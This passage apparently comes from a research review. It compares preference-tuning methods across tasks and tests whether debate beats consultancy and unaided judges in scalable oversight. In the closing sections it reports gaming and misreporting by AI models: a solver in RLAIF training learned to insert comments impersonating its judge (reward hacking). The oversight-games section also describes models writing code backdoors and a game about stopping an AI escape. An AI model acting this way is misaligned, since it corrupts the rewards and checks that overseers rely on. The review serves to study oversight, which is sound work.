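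They say the consistently top performers are IPO, DPO, REINFORCE (a classic algorithm simpler than PPO), GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which imitates the best of several sampled answers. This holds for much of the group. With the smaller of their two judges, DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline (a less noisy version) are in the top five on both tasks. DPO won 62% on summarization and 67% on helpfulness and harmlessness, GRPO won 65% and 63%, and REINFORCE with a baseline won 66% and 64%.

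IPO is a clear exception. It tied for first on summarization with a 66% win rate but won only 48% on the other task, which ranked it 13th of 18 entries and no better than the model it started from. The drop was similar with a larger judge, from 69% to 51%. Best-of-N cloning fell from 64% to 52%.

Among all 18 entries, 32 of the 148 pairs without a tie (about 22%) change order across tasks. Of those 32, 25 involve IPO, best-of-N cloning or GPO (a generalisation of DPO and IPO), and the rest of the ranking is fairly stable.

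With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of almost 5 points. IPO beats PPO by 12 points on summarization and trails it by 9 on the other task, which gives a Gail-Simon statistic of about 3.3. That would be a significant reversal if these were the only two methods in the study. But the study has 18 entries, which make 153 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 11.6. No pair comes close to that. IPO's fall is still hard to dismiss, because its win rate drops 18 points between the tasks, about ten times the average.

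Methods with the same name can also differ. The DPO that Spangher and colleagues tested collects new preferences during training, while Li's learned from a fixed set of pairs. The good results Spangher and colleagues found on both tasks may not carry over to the fixed-pair version, which is more common.

### One set of training data, thirteen benchmarks

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, kept the training data fixed and varied the tests more widely. In one of their three set-ups, they further trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each of five methods: SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, a version of DPO that drops the reference model and adds an imitation term. The preference data came from chat, and the 13 benchmarks ranged from maths to physical common sense.

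Each of the five methods came first or tied for first on at least one benchmark, but KTO did so on six and never ranked below third. IPO had the best score on the chat test MT-Bench (7.60 out of 10, against 7.51 for KTO), so Saeidi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods.

DPO's rank changed the most. It came last on GSM8K with 33.6%, more than 4 points behind each of the others, and first on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with 68.2%. But it led KTO on TruthfulQA by only 1.2 points, well within noise for a test of 817 questions, so this is not reliable evidence that the order of those two methods reverses between tasks.

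The contrast between DPO and SFT is stronger. DPO trails SFT by 4.1 points on maths and leads by 18.8 on TruthfulQA. Counting only the error from the test questions gives a smaller sum of about 4.8, which is above the two-domain threshold. But that threshold is too low, because these are DPO's two most extreme results out of 13 benchmarks. Results also vary between training runs. In Li's experiment with 20 variants, the five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K. If the runs here varied by 2 points, the smaller sum would fall to about 1.5. DPO's lead on TruthfulQA would still be clear, but its deficit on maths could be due to chance.

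### Away from the training data

Li's results suggest that differences between methods disappear outside the domain of the training data, but *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* reports a counterexample. Llama-3.1-8B was trained to summarize Reddit posts and then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. The scores measure how often a language model judge preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

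| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

The spread is about half as large on news as on Reddit posts, but at 24 points it is still wide. Eight of the 15 pairs change order. In the most striking case, PPO goes from 46 points behind DPO on Reddit posts to 1.6 points ahead on news. This is an extreme example of compression, not an established flip, because a 1.6-point lead would pass the test only with more than 5,000 prompts.

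PPO and SFT are a better candidate for a change in order. PPO trails by 15.3 points on Reddit posts and leads by 23.6 on news, and 200 prompts would be enough to establish that flip even after correcting for 15 pairs. However, PPO's training weakens this evidence, because PPO did worse on Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from, although it trained on Reddit preferences. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's known instability, which made the model forget what it had learned.

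With a second base model, OLMo-3-7B, the order does not flip. PPO beats SFT by about 5 points on Reddit posts and 3 on news. DPO drops by about 1 point between the two domains, compared with 32 points with Llama. The order on news therefore depends on both the base model and the distance from the training data.

The researchers also trained each method on synthetic data for the new domain. A larger model summarized news articles, and they treated its summaries as preferred over the originals. On Llama, this raised the news scores of SFT, KTO, ORPO, GRPO and DPO to between 78.5% and 83.4%, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five from 23 points to less than 5. Plain SFT on the synthetic summaries scored highest, so suitable data mattered more than the choice of preference objective. The synthetic data also made the methods' summaries more alike, and about 10% of them followed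 the larger model's stock phrasing.

### Five qualities and two base models

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They scored each model on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, defined as offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. The test prompts included some like those in training and some unfamiliar ones. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score is how often the trained model's answer was at least as good.

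The order of the methods can reverse depending on which quality is measured. On familiar prompts, DPO beats ORPO on proactivity by 90% to 66% but loses on conciseness by 49% to 65%. Both gaps are many times larger than the error from the test prompts, and the same method leads on each quality in the two sets of unfamiliar prompts that have scores. DPO tends to write long answers, which helps when a refusal should include advice but hurts when a short reply would do. The main reservation is that the judge agreed with human raters on only 63% of conciseness ratings, compared with 85% for proactivity.

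Janiak and colleagues also conclude that PPO best balances these two qualities, but their tables give inconsistent conciseness scores for it. One table reports 64% on familiar prompts, while the error rate in another implies 31%, which would make PPO the least concise method.

The safety results are consistent across tables. The next table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better. The first set of prompts resembles the training data, and the other two come from different sources. Best-of-16 samples 16 answers from the SFT model and uses a reward model to choose one.

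| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |

Here, the gaps between methods widen on prompts further from the training data. KTO and PPO score within 2 points of each other on familiar prompts but 37 points apart on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would see KTO slightly ahead and miss PPO's large safety advantage on DataAdvisor.

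KTO's small lead on familiar prompts gives a smaller sum of 6.3, which exceeds the threshold of about 4.2 for three domains but not the 9.4 needed after correcting for the 15 pairs in the table. The comparison between DPO and PPO passes the corrected test, with a smaller sum of about 16. DPO is safer on the first two sets, and PPO is safer on DataAdvisor.

These figures come from sampling at a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. At a higher temperature, DPO complied with 2.4% of the DataAdvisor requests and PPO with 2.0%, and the flip was no longer significant. The comparison also used only one trained model per method, so variation between training runs could account for differences of a percentage point or two.

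Changing the base model affected the order of DPO and KTO more than any change of prompts did. At the higher temperature, DPO was safer than KTO on all three sets with LLaMA-7B. DPO complied with 1.5%, 11.0% and 2.4% of requests, and KTO with 4.0%, 28.6% and 34.3%. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2, KTO was safer on all three sets. DPO complied with 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1% of requests, and KTO with 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8%.

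## Does debate beat consultancy and unaided judges on every kind of question?

Debate usually beats consultancy, but its results against a judge answering alone are mixed. The kind of question explains part of this difference, and the rest depends on who is judging and whether the consultant must defend answers it would not have given itself. Most experiments use AI judges and debaters without special training, and results can differ with human judges or trained debaters.

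### How the protocols work

In a debate with assigned roles, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model. In each round, both write a short argument. They can see the earlier rounds but usually not what their opponent is writing in the current one. After a fixed number of rounds, typically three, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In consultancy with assigned roles, the judge questions the consultant between rounds. Researchers run every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, and average the judge's two scores.

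In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater chooses, and the other must defend the remaining answer.

When a question is about a text, researchers can have the judge answer without debaters, both with and without the text. The judge's score with the text is a rough ceiling on what it could score with their help.

### Reading questions with a hidden text

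*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the best-known result in debate's favour. It used hard comprehension questions from QuALITY about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could read it and quote from it, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text. A consultant had 300 words per round and each debater had 150, so that the judge had the same amount to read in both settings.

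AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. On a set of 400 questions, debate also beat consultancy for every judge model.

Much of debate's success came from the verified quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it. Accuracy was higher with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments, so the judge seems to have gained more from the evidence than from the arguing.

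The gap between debate and consultancy also depends on how persuasive the models are. Khan and colleagues had each model write up to 32 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. With more versions to choose from, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies. The main comparison used the best of 16 versions for both protocols, so choosing from fewer would probably have given debate a smaller lead.

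### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results hold for other kinds of question. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to AI models. Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

In three reading tasks, only the debaters or consultant could see the text: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (graduate-level science questions) that included an expert's explanation of each answer. In five closed tasks, everyone had the same information: GPQA without the explanations, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) and grade-school maths. Only Pro 1.5 could judge the ninth task, MMMU, which had college-level questions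 with images.

With assigned roles, debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The result for images is less certain because the difference is reported as significant in the main text but as not significant in an appendix.

How debate compared with direct answering depended on the task and the judge. For the reading tasks in this table, the judge answering directly could not see the article.

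| Judge | Reading tasks | Closed tasks | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Direct answering better | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Direct answering better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

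For Pro 1.5, the order of debate and direct answering reverses between reading and closed tasks. Both differences are significant at the 5% level Kenton and colleagues used, so this counts as a ranking flip between two domains. But Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. On closed tasks the debaters had neither more information nor more ability than the judge, so the flip is weak evidence about overseeing stronger models.

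Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since both are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. With these two judges, debate has a clear lead on reading tasks but little or no lead on closed tasks. GPT-3.5's gain would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four judges, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0125.

Debate's lead on reading tasks also depends on whether the unaided judge can read the article. Every judge did best with the article, so on the same questions debate beats a judge without it and loses to a judge who has it. Debate's advantage on these tasks comes from the judge being unable to read the text, not from the subject of the questions.

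Most other details of the set-up made little difference. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from using one round instead of three or from letting the debaters speak in turn. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not noticeably help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either had no significant effect or lowered accuracy. Stronger debaters raised accuracy on reading tasks but had little effect on closed tasks, perhaps because a judge who can't see the text has to rely more on the debaters.

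Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it. On TruthfulQA, 6 of the 12 errors came from ambiguous questions that the debater with the wrong answer could interpret in its favour.

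### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues studied open roles by filtering the runs they already had. For open consultancy, they kept only the runs in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. For open debate, they kept every run, because one of the two debaters was always defending that answer. Debate's overall accuracy is therefore the same with open roles as with assigned ones, so any change in its ranking against consultancy must come from a change in consultancy's accuracy.

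Pro 1.5's own answer was right for 88% of reading questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. On reading questions, a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50% if the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for and 88% if it chose its own.

With open roles, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on reading tasks. On closed tasks, consultancy was ahead for the weaker judges and about level with debate for the strongest. The two were also about level on image questions. Debate had led in all three groups with assigned roles, even though the questions, models and debates were the same.

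Debate was still much better at catching mistakes. When Pro 1.5 had chosen the wrong answer, judges usually accepted it after a consultancy and rejected it far more often after a debate. But debate also led judges to reject more right answers. Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible would choose open consultancy here. Kenton and colleagues argue that noticing wrong answers may matter most for training, because accepting one rewards the model for a mistake.

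In these experiments, no change of task put consultancy ahead of debate, but changing the rule for which answer the consultant defends did. Unaided judges also beat debate when they were allowed to read the article. The consultant's role and what the unaided judge can read can therefore matter at least as much as the domain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that debate's advantage over consultancy appeared when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

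### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with open consultancy. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their views, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole problem in both cases.

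The tests were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. Let a be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts and d the number of wrong solutions it rejects. Let b be the number of wrong solutions it accepts and c the number of right solutions it rejects. Then

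F1 for right solutions = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2d / (2d + b + c)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. This matters because consultancy tends to make judges accept more solutions, whether right or wrong.

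The next table gives the gain from debate over open consultancy in points of macro-F1, with 95% intervals. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the solution for itself in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
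| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Coding | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Coding | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

The three large gains remain significant after correction for five comparisons. The other two results rule out large gains, but the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

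The domain alone can't explain this split, because debate produced a large gain in one coding pairing and none in two others. Debate helped in both puzzle pairings, but those used different and more capable models. Elasky and colleagues didn't test any pair of models on both kinds of task, so they couldn't separate the effect of the task from that of the models.

The paper proposes that debate helps only when two conditions both hold. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. This critic-judge gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairings, slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference does not explain why debate helped in only three.

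The judge must also check what the critic claims. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the solution themselves. The gpt-oss judge did this far less often when it had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to summarize the opinion instead. Kenton and colleagues saw a related problem on PrOntoQA, where the judge often failed to use a valid objection.

Five pairings are too few to confirm the explanation, which Elasky and colleagues call a hypothesis. If the critic-judge gap had nothing to do with debate's benefit, the three largest gaps would still fall on the three successful pairings one time in ten. The gap and the benefit are also partly linked by construction, since a judge who does badly alone widens the gap and leaves more room for improvement. The two conditions held together or failed together in every pairing, so the data can't show whether either would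 be enough alone.

The back-and-forth of debate added almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain came from one independent check, the critic's opening verdict. Judges in the successful pairings did equally well when they saw only that verdict, and they reached the same decision as with the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

Adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic. In a preliminary coding experiment, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend a solution. Compared with ordinary consultancy, macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 2.1 points with the larger Qwen models and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

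### The same coding problems with a different judge

Elasky and colleagues then kept the coding transcripts from their largest Qwen pairing and changed only the judge and its instructions. They originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The simpler instructions left out both requests. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
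|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks here even though the domain stays the same. Debate's score barely changes, but consultancy's rises to close the gap, and the last gain of 1.9 points is no longer significant. The smaller judge had been rejecting correct solutions when it followed the sceptical instructions without a critic's view. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

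Debate's lead over a judge who sees only the solution shrinks in the same way. With the original instructions, the smaller judge scored 66.1 alone and 83.3 after a debate, while the larger judge scored 80.1 and 83.7. The gpt-oss judge, which gained nothing from debate, already scored 79.2 alone. Simpler instructions lowered its scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software could not read.

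Changing the judge can also reverse the effect of debate. In one set-up in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068). The drop is about 1.8 standard errors, so the smaller Gail-Simon sum is about 3.3. That would pass the threshold of 2.71 if these were the only two judges, but the paper presents them as examples, so the calculation overstates the evidence.

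Errors in the answer key can also distort the comparison. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, but 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced the increase to faulty tasks and tests. A later automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, but its tests required one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, so a sensible verdict was scored as a mistake.

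### Four oversight games

Scores from different oversight methods can also be hard to compare because guessing succeeds more often with some methods than with others. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies four games in which an overseer faces a model that tries to defeat it. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

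Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the overseer on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. With that gap, the stronger model should win about ten out of eleven direct comparisons. The estimates allow for oversight in stages, with each checked model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest among the protocols tested. But Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses a coin is right in 50% of debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Debate's estimate is only 1.7 points better than guessing. Each method also had its own task, so the figures don't show which would work best on a shared one.

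The trends within each game are more informative. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, and the pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, neither skill changed much with capability, though this exception may be due to chance because each dataset had only 20 questions. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, although these were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

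### Experts who may change their minds

Debate forces at least one side to keep defending a wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the models change sides. Two expert models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the specific claim or step causing the disagreement. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

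Jiang and colleagues compared this with debate and with double consultancy, in which both experts make their case without interacting. They used two pairs of experts, two weak judges and multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a broader graduate-level test) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table gives the judge's accuracy on each test, averaged over the four combinations of judge and expert pair.

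| Test | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24.1% | 56.3% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 17.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 65.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.4% | 55.3% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and expert pair. Debate beat double consultancy in only four of the 12 and scored about 8 points lower on average, so Jiang and colleagues' claim that the two interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy doesn't hold for debate.

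The judge alone is an easy baseline to beat here. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right, so picking an expert at random would score 50%. Debate's average is no better than that. Always siding with the stronger expert in each pair would score 64.6%, more than any protocol averaged.

Disagreement resolution beats double consultancy on GPQA but does worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a reversal that comes entirely from one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution does better on all three tests. For GPT-4o and Claude, the reversal is significant on the Gail-Simon test when Gemma-3-4B is the judge, because the smaller of the test's two sums is about 5, above the three-domain threshold of 4.2. It is not significant when GPT-4o-mini is the judge, and correcting for the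 other comparisons would raise the threshold for both judges.

Whether debate or disagreement resolution does better also depends on how strong the judge is. For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, while debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones.

The method assumes that the experts follow instructions, reason honestly and have a fair sense of how likely they are to be right. These assumptions matter because the judge adds very little. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, including when it was wrong. Selecting only questions with one correct expert also leaves out cases where both experts start wrong. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. But a debater has a reason to expose its opponent's errors, while two experts who agree on a false answer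 give the judge no objection to check.

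## Does debate keep its lead with human judges and in training?

Researchers have also tested debate with human judges and debaters, and have used it to train models. These variations don't change the test domain, so if the ranking of techniques changes with them, that isn't evidence about the domain's effect.

### Skilled debaters and GPT-4

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human judges and the same task throughout, but changed who argued. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Khan and colleagues later used, and the judges could not see the story. People, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued in one half of the experiment, and GPT-4 argued in the other. Judges decided when to stop and lost points for each extra round.

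| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | +10 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 | 6 |

Debate leads with human debaters and trails with GPT-4 debaters, but the deficit is only about a third of a standard error. Debate's margin differs by 12 points between the two settings, with a standard error of about 8, so the data don't establish that debate helps more when the debaters are human. The lead with human debaters is only just significant (p = 0.04).

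GPT-4 was bad at lying, which could still explain a real difference. When consultants defended the wrong answer, judges believed humans 40% of the time but GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). A consultant that lies badly misleads few judges, so debate has less room to improve accuracy. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and it often repeated quotes.

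Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July. The group of debaters changed over those months, so some of the differences may also come from who took part.

### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in that experiment knew nothing about the stories and nearly always started close to 50-50. People who check AI systems on public questions will often have a view already. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources, presented arguments on 121 factual claims. The judges gave an answer before and after each session.

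Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judgments were still right at the end.

Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points among sceptics (p = 0.2). The two leads differ by 10.5 points with a standard error of about 6, which could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that debate works mainly for people with mainstream views. The true standard error is probably larger, because each person judged several claims and their sessions are not independent.

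The conference version of the paper adds a second domain, claims about climate change, and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two. With human judges and assigned roles, debate therefore stayed ahead when the subject changed, although its lead may have shrunk.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also had people judge debates on topics they were unlikely to know. Its 507 participants considered claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and each person in the debate group saw only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

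This is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it first appears. The percentages come from 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group finished 8.9 points ahead, with a standard error of 7.6, and its final score is not significantly better than chance. Its gain was much larger, but it also started 10 points lower, and a group that happens to start below 50% can move back towards it just because some people guess again.

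### The same debates with AI judges

The same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). This judge was therefore more accurate before either protocol than after it. Its accuracy was higher after debates (79.0%) than after consultancies, so its results don't favor consultancy over debate.

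The judges' prior knowledge may explain the contrast between people and AI models better than the kind of judge does. The larger AI models started at 85% to 93% accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, while the people in the debate group started at 41%. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. It barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2, the one model that had clearly gained from debate without such instructions.

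However, room for improvement isn't enough for debate to help a judge. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, started at 72.3% without any planted belief and fell to 47.5% after debates. This is consistent with *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which reports that debate improves on consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### An adviser that is usually right

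In all of these experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. Most people who consult an AI system expect it to be right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the system was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and made sure this was true.

Each of the 192 participants in their first study answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. All participants could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

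Participants who read both arguments ended at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, but the first group did not improve significantly more. Neither group beat the 75% that a person would score by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments did help on questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges and open consultancy.

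The result was similar when people had more time and could use outside sources. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the model's answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even the wrong ones.

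The 10-point leads that Michael and Rahman found with human judges may therefore not carry over to an adviser that is usually right.

### Debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first such training to make judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt produced no significant improvement. The 2024 paper used reading questions about a passage hidden from the judge and assigned each debater a side.

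In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether debate improves the trained model's own answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The method's main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They compared three sources of reward:

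- **Judge alone:** the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** a second copy of the model, the critic, also writes a short critique, and the judge reads both.
- **True answers:** a program checks the final answer, with no judge involved.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Apart from penalties for bad formatting or excess length, the solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was one minus that share. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The same model learned both roles at once.

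Peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate is better, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 2.1-point lead comes from four debate runs, which differed in their settings, and three runs with the judge alone. If peak accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead would be about 2.8 standard errors, but with a standard deviation of 2 points it would be about 1.4.

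Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because engineers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked. They need a method that stays accurate even if they train for too long. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training went on, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

### How the judge lost its reliability

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses the same four counts as macro-F1, with a and b for the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and c and d for the right and wrong ones it rejects:

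MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 3 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 90% and an MCC of 0.77. If the judge starts accepting nearly everything, say 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 74%, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

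Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks and the MCC held up much longer.

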